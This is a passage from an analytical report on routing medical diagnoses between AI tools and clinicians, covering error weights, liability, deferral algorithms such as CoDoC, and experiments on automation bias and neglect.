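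(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² = 196

or roughly 200 cancers. At the cancer rate in the Korean screening study, about 0.6%, a service would have to screen about 33,000 women with dense breasts to find 200 cancers.

Comparing the AI with the radiologist takes fewer cancers if both read the same ones. Suppose both miss the same 5% of cancers, the AI alone misses another 15%, and the radiologist alone misses another 5%. About 155 cancers are then enough, compared with 400 split across two separate samples. This is another reason to record the clinician's unaided answer alongside the AI's.

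A clean record can also mislead. If a tool makes no errors on 300 cases, the highest true error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1%. A hospital that sends 20,000 such cases a year to the tool could see up to 200 errors. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

Searching many subgroups, on the other hand, can produce false positives. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't differ, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that need confirmation in a larger sample. The hip program's 50% error rate on abnormal bones is probably too high, because Oakden-Rayner's team defined the group after noticing it among the errors, then counted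 those same errors in its error rate.

A hospital can sometimes act before it has proof. If doctors have time to read the dense-breast cases, it can go by its best estimate, which is that the AI misses more of them, and set an early review date. It needs firmer evidence before it takes patients away from a clinician.

### How much worse an AI error is

The weight w, the number of clinician errors that one AI error counts for, has to come from people's values as well as from data. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 Swedish physicians and 500 members of the public. In one scenario, a nurse assessing chest pain recognises 84 of 100 emergencies. The physicians wanted AI to recognise 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also unnecessarily refers 66 of 100 other patients, and both groups wanted AI to refer no more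 than 50.

If the physicians' answers are treated as weights, an AI miss is about three times as bad as a nurse's (16 ÷ 5), and an AI false alarm is only 1.3 times as bad (66 ÷ 50). The public's answer implies no finite weight, and no test could confirm that an AI tool never misses an emergency. This reading may be too literal, since people might demand better results from AI only because they see no point in replacing a nurse with something equally good. Fewer than half of the physicians and a third of the public replied.

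A small poll of Danish radiology staff gave a lower figure. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked 45 coworkers what error rate was acceptable in diagnosing knee arthritis. With one outlier excluded, the average answer was 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans, a ratio of 1.7. In earlier tests, the department's AI program had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10% to 14%, so the humans roughly met the standard set for them, while the AI's error rate was nearly twice what respondents would accept.

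Who handles the invented polyps could depend on which survey the hospital uses. At a weight of 1.7, the AI's 12 errors count as about 20, fewer than the pathologists' 30. At 3.2, they count as about 38, so the polyps go back to the pathologists unless the hospital also counts the time saved.

One argument for a higher weight is that AI errors may do more harm. Louis Plesner's team studied AI that reports normal chest X-rays unaided. He told RSNA that such a tool has to be more sensitive than a radiologist because it doesn't interpret findings in light of the clinical situation. That reason would apply less to a tool that also receives the patient's history. Lenskjold and colleagues reject a general rule that AI must do better than people. They argue that reasonably accurate AI may be worth using in a short-staffed department even if it is slightly less accurate than a clinician.

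### What happens to doctors who overrule AI

When a clinician sees the AI's output, the threat of a lawsuit may affect the decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, which sells radiology software, the share who held the radiologist liable depended on the AI's answer:

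| | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. A catalogue that records false alarms could therefore help a doctor who had good reason to overrule the AI. It could presumably also hurt a doctor who overruled the AI on a type of case where the catalogue showed the AI to be more accurate.

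How radiologists use the AI also affects mock jurors' judgments. In a second study, nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reported that the figure fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. The jurors were reacting to written cases, so their responses may not predict real verdicts. But if radiologists start to accept more of the AI's alarms to protect themselves, patients will have more unnecessary scans, and error rates measured without that pressure will no longer apply.

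*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians may absorb the blame for errors they can barely control. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a thyroid nodule that looks harmless to a specialist but suspicious to an AI tool. Accepting the warning may lead to a needless biopsy, while overruling it exposes the specialist to a claim if the nodule proves cancerous. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a court didn't hold the developer of a heart-screening tool liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

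The American Medical Association wants laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended, with liability falling on developers and on hospitals that require a tool's use. One counterargument is that the clinician's employer usually pays the damages anyway. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally, and that developers who never pay have little reason to improve their products. Liability bears directly on routing because a hospital might prefer to show a clinician the AI's output, even where the AI does better alone, to shift the blame to the clinician who signs off.

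### Whether treatment decisions should stay with people

American physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman give a different reason to keep people involved. In a commentary summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that someone must be accountable for that choice. A patient's other illnesses or goals may mean that good care differs from the "technically correct answer."

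On this view, no error rate would justify leaving treatment to AI alone, so the rules should state the restriction as a limit on the type of task, not as a large value of w. A clinician's signature is not enough either, because Parsons and Rodman say that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves a hundred AI treatment plans an hour would not meet that standard. Broad protection from liability might weaken the doctor's stake, although doctors would still have their reputations and their relationships with patients to consider.

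*Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) questions the assumption that a well-trained doctor with enough time will be there to take responsibility. Price argues that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest, and mentions a program that checks for diabetic eye disease without an ophthalmologist. In a clinic without an ophthalmologist, f(x) is the expected harm of leaving the patient's eyes unexamined, which may be far greater than the harm from a specialist's occasional mistakes. An AI tool that would be a poor choice for a patient in a teaching hospital could therefore be the right choice for the same patient in that clinic.

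## Simulations that route recorded cases

A hospital with good records can try out a routing rule before any patient depends on it. It needs past cases for which it has the clinician's answer, the AI's output and the eventual outcome. It applies the rule to each case in hindsight and keeps only the answer that the rule would have used. If r is 1 for a case that the rule sends to a clinician and 0 for a case that it leaves to the AI, the number of errors that would have followed is the sum over all cases of

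(1 − r) × [AI wrong] + r × [clinician wrong]

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The same records work for any rule, so comparing a hundred rules costs little more than testing one.

A simulation that routes recorded cases is accurate only if clinicians would have given the same answers had they received only the cases routed to them. They gave the recorded answers while reading every case, including the many easy ones that a routing rule would remove. The remaining cases would be harder, a larger share would involve disease, and clinicians might have more time for each. Karla Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, so clinicians' answers might differ if they saw only the routed cases. Other researchers have relied less on recorded answers. Agarwal and colleagues based a routing policy on an experiment with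 radiologists, and the Swedish MASAI trial routed mammograms as women were screened.

### Predicting who will misread an eye photograph

Raghu and colleagues ran an early simulation of this kind in 2019 on diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then agreed on a final grade, which served as the reference standard. The doctors' individual decisions were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the AI's about 4%. Routing lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

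To decide whether doctors or the AI should read each photograph, the researchers had to estimate how likely each was to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They trained two small neural networks, separate from the one that made the diagnosis. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about a photograph, and the other predicted whether the AI's grade would differ from the doctors'. The researchers then gave the AI the photographs where the doctors' predicted error exceeded the AI's by the most. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way would look easy.

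The doctors had a lower chance of error than the AI on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the improvement came from doctors spending more time on the photographs the AI didn't take. If the AI takes half the photographs, the doctors can grade each of the others twice for the same total work. The simulation represented this by drawing extra grades from the records. A hospital that used the time saved to employ fewer doctors would lose that part of the benefit.

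The researchers also tried a simpler rule based only on the AI's uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is its estimated probability that the patient needs a specialist. This value is highest at m = 0.5. The rule did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, but the two error predictors did better than the rule. Ranking the photographs by the actual error rates did much better still. No hospital could do that, because it requires knowing the correct answers, but the result suggests that better predictions of who will be wrong would be useful.

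With both predictors, the researchers could identify a group containing 44% of the photographs on which the AI made no errors, compared with 35% using uncertainty alone. If the AI really made no errors on a group, giving AI errors extra weight (w) could not justify routing that group away from the AI. But the researchers located the first error using the same test photographs, so the AI might make errors within that 44% on a new set.

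### Leaving only the confident mammograms to AI

An AI tool that is worse than radiologists on average can still improve a screening service. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used records from eight German screening sites to test an AI tool made by Vara, the company that funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The tool cleared mammograms that it confidently rated normal and flagged those that it confidently rated suspicious. A radiologist read the rest without seeing the AI's opinion. At two sites whose images the developers had not used for training, the results were:

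| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, unaided | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident cases, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The last row adds the published gains of 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points to the radiologist's figures. The AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations, so the radiologist would have had far fewer to read.

The simulation treated every confident AI output as final. The researchers chose this partly to avoid guessing how radiologists would respond to the AI. In a real service, the tool would warn a radiologist who was about to clear a suspicious mammogram, and the radiologist could dismiss the warning. The researchers calculated the simulated sensitivity as if radiologists never dismissed these warnings.

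The gain in specificity also depends on radiologists reading mammograms as they did before. They would read roughly 37% of the healthy women's mammograms, after the AI had removed the obviously normal ones. If this made them warier and raised their false alarm rate on the mammograms they read by about 2.7 percentage points, the 1.0-point gain would disappear (0.37 × 2.7 = 1.0).

The data included only cancers that the screening programme had found. The radiologist's 87.2% is therefore measured against the cancers that two readers together found, not against all cancers present. Because the study left out interval cancers, it can't show whether the AI would have caught any that both readers missed.

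### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC, the program mentioned earlier that chooses between an AI's answer and a clinician's, also relies on the AI's confidence score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, described it in a preprint, and Nature Medicine published a version in 2023. It works with a finished AI tool and needs no access to the tool's inner workings:

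1. The hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the clinician and the AI are right at each score, separately for diseased and healthy patients.
3. The hospital chooses how much sensitivity should count relative to specificity.
4. CoDoC calculates, for each score, whether asking a clinician would improve the weighted total, and defers wherever it would.
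5. For a new patient, the AI produces a score. If it falls in a deferral range, clinicians diagnose the case in the usual way, without the AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

A hypothetical service with 10,000 women shows how this produces a range. Its AI calls a mammogram suspicious at a score of 0.4 or more, and the hospital would accept up to 20 extra false alarms to find one more cancer.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | AI's answer | Effect of asking a radiologist instead | Who decides |
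|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 4 | Normal | 2 more cancers found, 270 more false alarms | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 800 | 10 | Normal | 7 more cancers found, 70 more false alarms | Radiologist |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 150 | 20 | Suspicious | 3 fewer cancers found, 100 fewer false alarms | Radiologist |
| 0.7 and above | 50 | 40 | Suspicious | 4 fewer cancers found, 6 fewer false alarms | AI |

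Among mammograms that score below 0.2, there would be 135 false alarms for each additional cancer found, which is too many. Between 0.2 and 0.4, there would be only 10. The radiologist therefore reads the 950 mammograms that score between 0.2 and 0.7.

CoDoC uses smooth curves instead of bands. When past cases include few cancers, many cut-offs fit them equally well, and smoothing gives a single answer that is less likely to depend on chance. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this with searching for the best thresholds directly, as Leibig and colleagues had done. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better when there were few past cases.

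The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months, a follow-up long enough to include interval cancers. British screening uses double reading, with a third opinion if necessary. Dvijotham and colleagues reported that CoDoC would have cut false positives by 25% with the same number of missed cancers, and reduced average readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the preprint, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a smaller cut of about 20%.

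With a different setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, but specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. That is about 14 more cancers found and 250 more false alarms. The researchers still classed specificity as no worse because their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, though a screening service might consider it worse.

### When the score cannot help

In a second test, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The records came from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, with a laboratory test of each person's sputum as the reference standard. For the three tools that improved, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. The other two were already much better than the radiologists.

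Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule based on those two tools' scores could have done better. Even when they let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained it on the test cases, it barely improved on the AI alone. Radiologists may have been right about some of the patients whom the tools got wrong, but the scores didn't separate those patients from the rest, so a rule would have needed other information to identify them.

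A score can sometimes reflect a weakness even if the router has no data about it. In the British data, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the first radiologist for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms, although age was not one of its inputs. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but not enough to beat the radiologist in that group.

Jia and colleagues object that confidence does not account for the stakes. This only partly applies to CoDoC, because a hospital can set how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm. But CoDoC applies that one trade-off to every case, so it handles two women with the same score the same way, even if a mistake would do far more harm to one of them. A hospital could fit separate rules for higher-risk patients, but it would first need to know which patients those are, which is the kind of information a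 catalogue contains.

### Training the AI and the router together

Raghu, Leibig and Dvijotham's teams all trained the AI to diagnose every case and then decided which cases it should keep. In learning to defer, the AI and the router train together, with the aim of minimising the same sum of errors that opened this section. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the best possible rule, which is to defer case x when

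P(clinician is right | x) ≥ P(the most likely diagnosis is right | x)

This is the routing inequality from earlier, with both parties' errors weighted equally and the clinician's time left out. Training the two together can help when the AI is too simple to learn every kind of case well, because it can concentrate on the cases it will keep and do badly on those it will hand over. But such an AI would be a poor adviser to the clinician who receives those cases.

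A neural network learns by small adjustments, but a count of errors changes only in jumps. Researchers therefore replace it with a smoother measure, usually by treating "ask the clinician" as one more possible diagnosis. For a case whose true diagnosis is y, the network minimises

−log p(y) − [clinician right] × log p(ask)

The first term raises the probability of the true diagnosis. The second raises the probability of asking, but only on cases the clinician got right.

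This becomes harder with several clinicians. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) showed that if every clinician who was right adds a term to the training loss, a case that nine clinicians got right influences training ten times as much as a case that all nine got wrong, so the cases clinicians find hardest count least.

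One published remedy rewards only the correct clinician whom the network already rates highest. Suppose a generalist pathologist and a specialist in a rare tumour both diagnose that tumour correctly, but the network rates the generalist slightly higher. Training then raises the generalist's rating and lowers the specialist's. Over many cases, the network can stop sending work to the specialist. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by separately estimating each expert's chance of being right. In their synthetic tests, the rare specialists kept receiving cases, but their real data were everyday images and forest-cover records, not medical cases.

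### Differences between clinicians

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, May 2026) describes a router for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. It selects which cases to defer and which expert should get each one. The study combined three collections of eye photographs and included 12 experts, not all of whom were available for every photograph. The router uses the AI's output and uncertainty, the photograph's quality, how unfamiliar it looks, and the cup-to-disc ratio, a measure of the hollow that glaucoma enlarges in the head of the optic nerve. On 899 test photographs, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the AI alone to 96.0% with the router, which sent 43.7% of cases to an expert.

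The published rates show where the improvement came from. Of the 899 photographs, 133 showed glaucoma:

| | Missed glaucoma | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9 | 211 |
| With the router | 15 | 21 |

Compared with the AI alone, the router prevented 190 false alarms but missed six more cases of glaucoma. Zhan counted a missed case as only a third worse than a false alarm, and under that weighting the router is much better. A hospital that considered a missed case more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the AI alone.

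Many of the experts' answers were also artificial. One collection had experts' outlines of the optic nerve but lacked the full set of diagnoses, so Zhan generated them with a formula that required a minimum number of experts to be right about each photograph. As a result, no photograph could be misdiagnosed by every expert. For another collection, Zhan borrowed diagnoses from similar-looking photographs with the same true answer. Only the third, with 336 test photographs, had real diagnoses from five ophthalmologists. There too, false alarms fell, from 86 to 6, while missed cases rose, from 4 to 8.

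### Clinicians who change

An individual's accuracy can also vary over time. In November 2026, Mou and colleagues used chest X-rays from Stanford to test a router that accounts for this. They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy fell during each day, recovered somewhat after a break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. Given one X-ray with an abnormality and one without, ordinary learning to defer ranked the abnormal one higher 79.2% of the time, averaged over 14 findings. The new router raised this to 83.7% by sending the radiologist fewer cases when their accuracy was low.

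The researchers based the daily pattern on a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare, so real gains would probably be smaller. In Krupinski and colleagues' study of fractures, a day's work lowered a similar measure of accuracy by only about three percentage points.

In a parallel test with everyday photographs, the router could use both the person's position in the session and whether their recent answers had been right. Without the recent results, performance fell by at most 0.36 percentage points, as long as the person's accuracy followed the usual pattern. If the same is true in medicine, a hospital could get most of the benefit from the rota, without tracking anyone's mistakes. Tracking helped more when someone's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the router gets results only for the cases it defers. Once it stops sending cases to a tired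 radiologist, it gets no data showing when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check, and warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff.

Routing can itself change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this, and its results challenge the assumption in all these simulations that performance stays the same. The researchers first applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs making up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If a caseload had the same proportions as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the cases sent to the clinician.

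They then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, that fell to 62%. When most of the galaxies were not smooth, people likewise did worse on those. Participants seem to have expected a more even mix, because after a long run of identical answers they became more likely to switch to a wrong one.

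The opposite happened in breast screening, where radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. The galaxy sorters had no training beyond a few examples, and nobody told them what mix to expect, whereas radiologists know that most screened women are healthy. Both results show that accuracy depends on the mix of cases, so a hospital should remeasure its clinicians' error rates after routing starts. Neither result can be used to correct a simulation's figures for clinicians. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be an uneven mix, which would take almost no effort.

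### A learned router or a written catalogue

A learned router can pick up patterns that nobody has named, as CoDoC did with women over 70. But it can use only the information it receives, and a score from a biopsy slide won't show that the patient has had a transplant. A catalogue can draw on the notes, the request form or the rota, but it contains only patterns that somebody has noticed and measured.

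These routers and a catalogue of failure modes also differ in how easily a clinician can check them. CoDoC's rule is a few ranges of scores, which anyone can read, but the ranges don't show which patients fall inside them. Raghu and colleagues' error predictors are neural networks, so the practical way to find out what they do is to look at where they send cases. A catalogue entry states the type of patient, the evidence and the review date, and a pathologist who thinks it is wrong can say why. A hospital could use its catalogue to audit a router by taking the past cases that match each entry and counting how many the router would have sent to the clinician or the AI, whichever does better on them.

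Rare failures are the hardest for a learned router. In the earlier example, 1,000 slides have a score of 0.95, and the AI gets 50 of them wrong, including all 20 that show one disease. A router that uses only the score must either leave all 1,000 to the AI and accept the 50 errors, or send all 1,000 to a pathologist. If the 20 slides are among 60 whose request forms mention the same symptom, a written rule could send the pathologist only those 60.

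A router that examines the image might learn to recognise the disease, but it needs examples. The part of the British data used to fit CoDoC's curves contained 243 cancers, so a variety that makes up 1% of cancers would appear two or three times. Even if the AI missed all of them, they would hardly affect a total dominated by common cases. Zhan's router measures how unfamiliar an image looks, which may catch some rare diseases, but not those that resemble normal tissue. A catalogue has the same shortage of examples for estimating an error rate, but an entry can also be based on a known gap in the training data, as the transplant rule for COBIx is.

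### Adding named failure modes to a router

A router could combine the two approaches by using the features named in a catalogue alongside the AI's score. Zhan's router comes close, since it uses cup-to-disc ratio and image quality, which a clinician would recognise. But to see what each part of the system contributed, Zhan removed terms from the training objective, not the features, so the results can't show whether the features improved on confidence alone. Raghu and colleagues did show that combining predictions of doctors' errors and the AI's errors worked better than using the AI's uncertainty, but a neural network had learned both predictions from the images.

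Existing records would allow a direct test. Dvijotham and colleagues knew the age and breast density of the women in the British data but used them only to compare results between groups. Someone could fit CoDoC once with the score alone and again with separate curves for women with dense breasts, then count the errors each version makes with the same number of radiologist readings. Each curve would be fitted to fewer cancers, which could make the estimates less reliable. CoDoC improved results in one American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from, so the test may be feasible for fairly common features, though not for a disease seen two or three times.

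The two strongest tuberculosis tools would make a particularly clear test because almost no rule based on their scores alone could improve on them. Any substantial gain from adding a named feature, such as lung scarring from an earlier infection, would have to come from the feature.

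## Experiments with clinicians who see the AI's answer

The usual remedy for a known weakness in clinicians is to show them the AI's output and let them decide, as Jia and colleagues proposed. Researchers can't test whether this works by simulating past cases, because those simulations mostly use answers that clinicians gave on their own. They have to observe clinicians judging cases both with and without the AI's answer.

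### An accurate program and no average gain

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction added, with the clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received. Most radiologists read different patients' X-rays under each condition, but 68 read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI.

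The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the patient's history.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Given one X-ray with an abnormality and one without, it ranked the abnormal one higher 85% of the time. Optimally combining its prediction with the radiologist's would have raised this to 88%.

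Seeing the AI's prediction brought the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to it. But on average they got no closer to the right answer, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the right answer by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. The AI also helped when the radiologists had been unsure, but worsened their performance when they had been confident that nothing was there. A second opinion from AI may therefore not easily correct some of the errors in the clinicians' catalogue, such as the pathologists' confident mistakes in grading dysplasia.

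### Two mistakes in combining the answers

More information should never make a decision worse on average if the person uses it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they combined the two sources. It uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

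A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with their own reading correctly would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1), and would count only what the AI's evidence added to what they already knew. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own reading a weight of 0.87 (d). They call giving the AI much too little weight compared with one's own reading "automation neglect".

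The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. If the AI's prediction used no other evidence, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. Counting the shadow twice at full weight would raise it to 62%. Using the estimated weights, and leaving out any constant in the model, would raise it to about 40%. If a false alarm is half as bad as a missed disease, follow-up is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above one in three, so the AI's agreement would lead to an unjustified follow-up.

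Underweighting alone would be fairly harmless. The researchers proved that a radiologist who gave proper weight to their own reading, and merely moved too little towards the AI, would never do worse for having seen it. Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can push the estimate in the wrong direction. They sorted readings by how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would be expected to respond, then measured what happened:

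| Expected response to the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not far enough | 24.7% | 11.1 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | 3.3 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 4.3 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes cancel almost exactly, which is why the average gain was nil.

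### A policy that mostly keeps them apart

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Unlike most simulations, theirs had measured performance for all three. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, roughly what they had paid, whether or not the radiologist saw the AI. The AI's reading was free. From the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, they estimated that a false alarm was half as costly as a missed disease. For each level of the AI's prediction, the policy picks the option with the lowest

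(cost of a missed disease) × (expected errors, in missed-disease units) + (cost of the reading)

The results below are for cloudy areas in the lungs.

| Cost of a missed disease | With radiologists as they behaved | With radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | AI decides almost every case | AI decides almost every case |
| Very high | Radiologists take part in about half, mostly without seeing the AI | AI decides 21% alone at $10,000, and radiologists who see the AI decide the rest |

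Missing a serious disease costs far more than $100, so the lower row is more relevant. With real radiologists, the best policy in the experiment assigned most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. This policy could reduce errors and save about $5 per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

The exact shares are unlikely to hold today. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray. The policy would probably assign more cases to a stronger program, and a program that also used the patient's history would remove some of the radiologists' advantage. The policy also considers one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment. But the radiologists made the two mistakes in combining evidence, and a better program wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

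The policy routes cases using only the AI's prediction. Routing by individual clinician looks less promising, because a later analysis of the same data found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted who would benefit from the AI.

### Four kinds of joint error

An average also can't show whether clinicians are accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler proposed separating three kinds of error: the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the clinician is right but follows the AI's wrong answer, or the clinician is wrong and overrules the AI's right answer. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, added a fourth, in which both are right at first and the clinician then switches to a wrong answer.

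They counted all four in an experiment where 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians first answered without AI, then answered again at least two weeks later with the help of an AI's answers and explanations.

| First answers | Cases | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 58 (right pair abandoned) | 795 |
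| Clinician right, AI wrong | 146 | 64 (clinician led astray) | 82 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 359 | 160 (AI overruled) | 199 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 131 (shared error remains) | 19 |
| All | 1,508 | 413 | 1,095 |

Clinicians were right in 66% of cases alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI was right in 80%. The reply reports that clinicians abandoned a right answer the AI had also given in 3.9% of cases (the counts give 3.8%). Wies and colleagues suggest that unconvincing explanations may have caused these changes. Clinicians may also have been inconsistent, since people sometimes change their minds when they judge the same lesion again weeks later. If so, some of the changes in the other rows were also unrelated to the AI.

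When the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the AI's agreement may make matters worse. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians may examine an output less thoroughly if it supports what they already suspect. Skill at resolving disagreements with the AI doesn't prevent this confirmation bias, because it occurs when the two agree.

The disagreements show when a clinician should see the AI's answer at all. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be right whenever they differ. Let k be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Let u be the share of its correct answers that clinicians then accept, and v the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Seeing the AI's answer beats the clinician alone if

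k × u > (1 − k) × v

and beats the AI alone if

(1 − k) × (1 − v) > k × (1 − u)

In the skin lesion data, u was 55% and v was 44%, so clinicians were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Ignoring cases where the first answers agreed, the shared arrangement is therefore the most accurate option only if the AI is right in 44% to 56% of disagreements. Below that range the clinician should decide alone, and above it the AI should. In this experiment the AI was right in 71% of disagreements. The range will differ elsewhere, but a narrow range is consistent with what Agarwal and colleagues found using different methods.

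The 15 strongest clinicians did worse with the AI, making 38 errors in 205 cases compared with 26 unaided, while the 20 weakest improved from 145 errors to 99 in 272 cases. Part of this contrast is an artefact of choosing the two groups by their unaided scores. Some people in the top group had been lucky the first time and some in the bottom group unlucky, so both groups would have moved towards the average on a second attempt even without the AI.

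### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means giving an AI's output more weight than it deserves, the reverse of the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues measured. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to earn the radiologists' confidence, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

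The best-known trial with language models is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases, 75 minutes and the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

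Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The 14-point difference is also an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, the drop on those averaged about 28 points.

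However, every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Half the recommendations in one group were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would tolerate.

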